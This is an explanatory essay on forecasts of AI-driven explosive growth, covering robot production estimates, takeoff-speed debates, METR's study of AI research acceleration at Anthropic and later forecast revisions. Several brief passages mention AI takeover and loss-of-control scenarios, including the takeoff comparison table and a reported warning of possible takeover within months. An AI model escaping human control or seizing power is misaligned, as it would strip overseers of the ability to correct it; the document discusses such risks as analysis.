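Todd describes the result as 30% growth once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000, but c in the model covers only the compute and electricity that AI needs to match a human worker, not the robot's body. Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, based on an estimate that the brain does 10^15 calculations a second. A $10,000 robot with $15,000 of compute would give 21% growth. With a $100,000 body, about the price of an industrial welding robot, growth would be 7%. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, the compute alone is too expensive for explosive growth at current prices. However, Erdil and Besiroglu expect the cost of computing hardware to halve roughly every two and a half years.

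The model also assumes that robots and machines wear out slowly. Todd assumes elsewhere that a robot lasts three years, so the economy would have to replace a third of its robots every year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if everything wore out at 30% a year, the saving rate would have to double to 40%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but Western countries generally haven't. The $10,000 robot makes very fast growth possible in the model, but it doesn't guarantee 30% growth.

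The growth described so far is exponential and assumes no new technology. If robots and AI also do research, this adds Todd's productivity loop. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth then becomes superexponential, even if doubling all the workers and machines raises output only about 1.6-fold.

### How quickly companies could build robots

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Todd estimates how many robots the world's car factories could make if companies converted them. The factories produce about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg in total. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes the conversion is 50% efficient, which leaves about 840 million. He rounds this to a billion a year and thinks production might reach that rate in less than five years.

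Todd also expects robots to become much cheaper. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as it did for solar panels, ten doublings would lower the price from $100,000 to about $10,000. A robot working around the clock for three years would then cost 40 cents an hour, or under a dollar with maintenance and electricity, once the AI had become cheap to run.

Without the car factories, production would have to grow from about 10,000 robots a year to a billion. That is nearly 17 doublings, which would take about 17 years if output doubled annually, a rate Tesla often reached with cars. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2–10 times faster than any in the past.

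Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in reply that a wartime effort might increase production tenfold a year and reach a billion robots in five years. He guessed that it would take about one year with superintelligence in charge. Todd agreed that superintelligence could bring a further fivefold speed-up, but doubted that production had grown tenfold a year for five years in a row during the Second World War.

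The historical record supports Todd's doubt. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that American fighter production rose 2.8-fold a year during the war and tank production 4.5-fold. Synthetic rubber production grew fastest, at 4.65-fold a year, but started from almost nothing. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take seven and a half years at the rate for rubber and eleven at the rate for fighters.

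Weight is also a poor guide to how many robots a car factory could make. A reader of Todd's post objected that parts supply limits factories more than assembly does, and that a robot's many precise joints make it more like a medical robot than a car. The reader expected the expansion to take 20 years. Denain and Rivière compare factories by floor space and find that a car plant makes about 0.1 cars per square foot a year, while a planned robot factory would make about 0.09 robots. At that rate, the world's car factories could make about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's estimate and slightly below the range of 100 million to a billion in his 2026 article. The 0.09 figure is based on one company's target, which Denain and Rivière cut by 40%, and production lines could improve.

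Denain and Rivière also check the supply of parts. Most are plentiful, but high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, are scarce. A typical humanoid in their study needs six of one type and four of another, so current output would allow only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if all of it went to robots. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking, so production could grow 10–30-fold if demand surged.

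If robots became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 5–10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030, and more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. Their forecast is around a hundred times lower than Todd's billion, although it allows three years instead of five. If production then doubled every year from 10 million, it would reach a billion in about 2037. Denain and Rivière assume people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots building robots, so their forecast describes how the loop might start, before it has had much effect. Some parts of the expansion could be quick, since companies have built factories in China in 6–9 months and converting an American car plant can take 6–10 months.

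### How far robots could multiply

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how quickly robots could double in number once they can do all physical work and AI controls them cheaply. In 2022, American manufacturers used physical capital worth about twice what they produced in a year, which suggests that machines could reproduce their own value in two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect good AI management to shorten this to about a year. They also compare the cost of a robot with the wages it could earn, and get a similar answer once they include the cost of new factories. Elsewhere in the same note they write "a few years", so the estimate is loose. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

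Before robots take over, AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces. Davidson and Hadshar think this might raise physical output about tenfold by bringing average workers and firms closer to the best ones and moving office workers into manual jobs. The extra output would help build the first robot factories, but the tenfold figure comes from combining several guesses.

Davidson and Hadshar think the ultimate limit is energy, not raw materials. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. 5% of this could power 100 trillion robots, or more than 10,000 per person, if each needed 100 watts, about as much as a human body. At the 300 watts that Todd gives for Tesla's Optimus, the limit would be about 33 trillion. Davidson and Hadshar also note that fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, which they take as evidence that machines might eventually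 reproduce that quickly. This is weak evidence about industry, because animals don't have to build chip factories to reproduce. But the energy limit is so far away that it gives no reason to expect growth to stop early.

### The economists' objections

Todd acknowledges that most economists doubt growth will become explosive and that financial markets don't seem to reflect it. One objection is that mass automation would leave people without wages, so nobody could buy what the robots made. He replies that wages would rise at first for work that AI could not yet do. More than half of Americans have a net worth above $100,000, and he expects them to become multimillionaires. Governments also collect about 25% of GDP in tax and redistribute most of it.

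This is a good reply to the claim that total demand would collapse, especially since companies would also be buying robots and chips. It is weaker on the question of who would benefit. Someone with $100,000 would need their assets to grow at least 20-fold to become a multimillionaire, and many people own little or live in countries with weak tax systems. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a related objection, that more robots would not mean more human consumers, so each person would have to consume far more. They think this has some force, but point out that raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply GDP without any new technology.

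Another objection is that AI will remain a tool that complements human workers. Todd replies that economists who find modest effects usually build this assumption into their models, and that explosive growth is hard to avoid if robots can fully replace workers. That holds in the models, but they don't show that robots will replace workers. Lee expects people and robots to work together for a long time, because a simple machine can often do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid could do all of it. He also thinks today's humanoids are much less durable than human bodies, and expects it to take 10–20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' intelligence, which may improve faster than their hardware. She thinks that AI will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand itself without people within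 ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty.

Even if robots did most of the work, some tasks might still need people, and those tasks could hold back the rest of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by assuming that a fraction f of tasks needs people and that machines can do unlimited amounts of everything else. Workers move to the remaining tasks, and output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ measures how well one task can substitute for another. The table uses ρ = −1, which makes tasks poor substitutes for each other.

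| Share of tasks left to people | Total rise in output | Extra annual growth if spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 times | 26% |
| 25% | 16 times | 15% |
| 50% | 4 times | 7% |

Human bottlenecks would therefore limit how far output could rise, but growth could still be very fast for a time. The figures are probably too high because they assume unlimited machine labour, and Erdil and Besiroglu admit that nobody has a good estimate of f. If people kept half of all tasks, growth would be several times today's rate but well short of explosive. Todd accepts that an industrial explosion might never start if there were enough tasks that robots could not do or were not legally allowed to do. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, given the money and military power at stake, but they see only about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed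 by explosive growth this century.

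## How fast Todd expects the change, and what has happened since

### The two camps

People who expect AI to transform the economy disagree about the takeoff, the period from AI that roughly matches human workers to AI that far exceeds them. Todd sorts them into two camps.

| | Faster takeoff | Slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Main loop | Algorithms, with chips and robots taking over later | Chips and robots |
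| Duration | 3–12 months for the intelligence explosion | 5–20 years for all three explosions |
| Example | *AI 2027* | Epoch AI's GATE model |
| Main worry | Sudden loss of control, or a few people gaining great power | People gradually losing influence |
| Typical background | Mathematics, philosophy, physics, computer science | Economics |

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, a company builds an automated coder in 2027. Todd describes a faster takeoff of this kind, in which his 10 million AI workers become about 300 million in less than a year while daily life carries on as before. The company then puts them to work on chips, robots and science. Todd considers this the most dangerous scenario because one company could have 10 or 100 times the brainpower of today's scientific community before unemployment had risen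 much.

The slower camp thinks an algorithmic loop is impossible but still expects all three explosions. GATE, Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. It then models the chip loop, in which each round of extra compute automates more tasks. According to Todd's summary for 80,000 Hours, under the model's default assumptions GDP doubles within five years, when it is growing 20% a year. After 15 years, GDP is 30 times larger and growing 50% a year, doubling every 21 months. There are also 500 billion AI workers by then, about 60 for every person alive today.

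In a May 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described a GATE scenario in more detail. It assumes that AI automates 10% of tasks in 2026, which he thought had not quite happened, and 100% in about 2030 or 2032. In this scenario, human wages rise tenfold. They keep rising for a while after full automation because AI takes time to spread, then crash several years later. If AI never learns the last 1% of tasks, people move into those and wages keep rising indefinitely.

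That last 1% matters much less for growth than for wages. The previous section gave a formula for human bottlenecks. With ρ at −1 and 1% of tasks left to people, it allows output to rise up to 10,000-fold, well above the thirtyfold rise considered here.

### Todd's forecast in February 2026

Todd thinks the algorithmic loop that the faster camp predicts is more likely than not, but he expects it to start later than they do and is unsure how far it would go. In the February article, he did not expect an automated coder in 2027 but thought one "very possible" within ten years.

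In one scenario he described as quite likely, progress continues but perhaps slows after 2028, as companies find it harder to keep adding compute. AI remains poor at long-term planning, strategy and learning on the job, but earns enough money and produces enough scientific breakthroughs to keep investors interested. Sometime in the 2030s, researchers overcome the last obstacles or find a new approach, and a fast takeoff follows later in the decade.

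People would have longer to prepare than in *AI 2027*, because more time would pass between the first obviously strange changes and the full explosion. But Todd warns that by then the world might have more intense conflicts and more robots, so a late takeoff would not necessarily be safer.

### Early signs of acceleration

Todd estimated in the article that AI boosted AI researchers' productivity by 3–30%, based partly on an informal poll of experts in AI risk. A note in the 80,000 Hours edition gives the figure as "330%", apparently because a dash dropped out of "3–30%".

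Within a few months, Todd was asking whether an acceleration had begun. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after its predecessor, and Mythos, a much stronger model, two months after that. Todd looked first at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months.

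A chart by the technology writer Ramez Naam supports a more sceptical reading, in which Anthropic was simply catching up. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google, and Mythos fell roughly on the existing trend. Todd thought this reading plausible. He also thought Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat.

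He doubted that AI assistance was the cause. Anthropic's researchers reported that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, and Mythos about four times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated the true figure for Mythos at around 1.6 times. Todd calculated that this would make AI progress only about 1.2 times faster overall, because progress also depends on compute.

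There were good reasons to distrust the staff's estimates. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025, and that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. But METR's own measurements have become less reliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that many developers now refuse to join a study that would make them work without AI. The study therefore loses many of the people AI helps most, which probably makes its estimate of the benefit too low.

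Todd concluded that it was too early to tell. If existing trends continued, he thought AI would probably reach something like human-level generality and start an intelligence explosion in 3–4 years. If they accelerated, it could take 1–2 years. Both estimates put this earlier than the scenario he had described in February.

In the May podcast he set out three possibilities without giving odds:

- AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and general human-level AI follows in about 2028–2030.
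- Bottlenecks and slower growth in compute delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- Current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

In February, Todd was shocked to hear that some of the forecasters with the best track records saw a 10% chance of automated AI research in 2026.

Todd also argued on the podcast that the evidence favours an algorithmic loop, because each year the research workforce grows 30–40% while algorithms become three times as efficient. Taken literally, these figures mean that algorithms double in quality more than three times for each doubling of researchers, far above the 1.2 in Davidson's model. But researchers' compute for experiments was also growing, so the ratio includes gains that came from compute rather than from extra researchers.

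Some of the other signs Todd wanted to watch have since been mixed. In spring, the price of renting an AI chip had risen 30% in four months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin put the rise since December at 50%, which suggests that demand for AI was still outrunning the supply of chips. At the start of the year, Anthropic's revenue had been growing at a rate that would multiply it by 81 in a year. It reached $47 billion a year in May by Wiblin's figures and about $65 billion in September by Todd's, which would multiply it by only about 2.6 in a year. These are rough figures from two sources, but they don't show the chip loop speeding up.

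### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

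METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Range from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
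| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR considered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Based on all its evidence, METR estimated a rate of about twice the old one and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

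METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between safety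 work and making its models more capable.

The benchmarks are also limited because they consist of well-specified tasks, and because Anthropic's models now score so highly on many benchmarks that there is little room left to measure improvement.

### Comparing METR's figure with Todd's

Todd's 3–30% is an estimate of how much more AI researchers get done, while METR's "twice as fast" is a measurement of how fast the models improve. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains in two steps why researchers' output must rise much more than the speed of model improvement.

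Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. If each normally provides half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If thinking and experiments matter equally, and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in researchers' work. Algorithms therefore improve three times as fast only if researchers work nine times as fast. The same calculation gives the effect of the other estimates:

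| Researchers' speed-up | Algorithms improve | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (top of Todd's range) | 1.14 times as fast | 1.07 times as fast |
| 1.6 times (Greenblatt on Mythos) | 1.26 times | 1.13 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic staff on Mythos) | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

Todd's own conversion gives a slightly higher result, turning Greenblatt's 1.6 into 1.2. Cotra raises the speed-up needed to double progress to perhaps tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff now report a speed-up of about twelvefold. The two figures are consistent, but staff estimates have been unreliable in the past.

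METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would require speeding up researchers sixfold. With the lower figure of 1.4, the same 80% share still implies that researchers were sped up nearly threefold. If METR is even roughly right about AI's share, the boost by October was far above Todd's range. His estimate may have been reasonable in February but out of date by autumn, because the models had improved so much.

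### Other explanations for the acceleration

The strongest public objection to METR's guess about AI's share comes from a pseudonymous blogger's collection of short posts, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which train by working through problems at length. AI coding agents were too weak at the time to explain this acceleration. Anthropic's models also began improving about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have the same cause, with Anthropic getting the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI.

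This would explain why the estimate falls when METR includes other developers. METR answers partly that the causes changed over time, and that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now even if it was not at the start. But Anthropic removed METR's reasons for believing this from the published version, so readers can't settle the question from public evidence. Future data could help, because a new training method should raise the rate of progress once, while a feedback loop should keep raising it. So far, nostalgebraist sees roughly steady progress on either side of Anthropic's jump.

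Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the public models understate the acceleration. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the argument, which one could make from the public models alone, that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

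AI also remains much weaker when it works without people. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

This result is compatible with METR's. A researcher can become much faster by handing coding and experiments to AI while still choosing which ideas to pursue. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Digital workers in Todd's sense would have to do those parts too. Epoch AI's test is evidence that the full algorithmic loop had not started, even if AI was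 already speeding up researchers.

### Todd's review of his forecasts

In October 2026, before METR published its study, Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

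His own forecasts were better than most but still mostly too slow:

| Subject | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026, and on track in October |
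| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high |

He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a math problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. In October he wrote that AI seemed to have solved such a problem the month before.

Todd says he made two mistakes. When progress sped up in 2024, he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, before he wrote the February article, so they don't show that the article's forecast of a 2030s takeoff was too slow. The review covers test scores, revenue and the use of AI at work, and Todd notes that he was right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

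### Forecasts since November

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A superhuman AI researcher is one so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

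They reached the 2027 date by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

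The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's study the biggest single influence on their forecasts, and most of the other data come from Anthropic. Before the study, under even their most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November was less than 4%. Such a surprise could mean that the model was wrong or that METR overestimated AI's share.

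Todd's latest statement on timing, a November post on X that Mowshowitz quotes, also points to 2027. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on automated research and found that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This is much earlier than the takeoff he described in February, but he presented it as the result of an extrapolation and did not give his own odds. The extrapolation also extends to a level of automation that Anthropic had not observed at all as of August.

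Others have also come to expect faster progress. Patel, who earlier in the year thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) attributes this change of view partly to AI's progress in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6–12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

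Ege Erdil, whose views are closer to the slower camp's, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in late November, so METR's study had not persuaded him to expect anything close to these dates. But full automation is a harder target than a superhuman AI researcher, so the gap between the camps is smaller than it appears from the dates.
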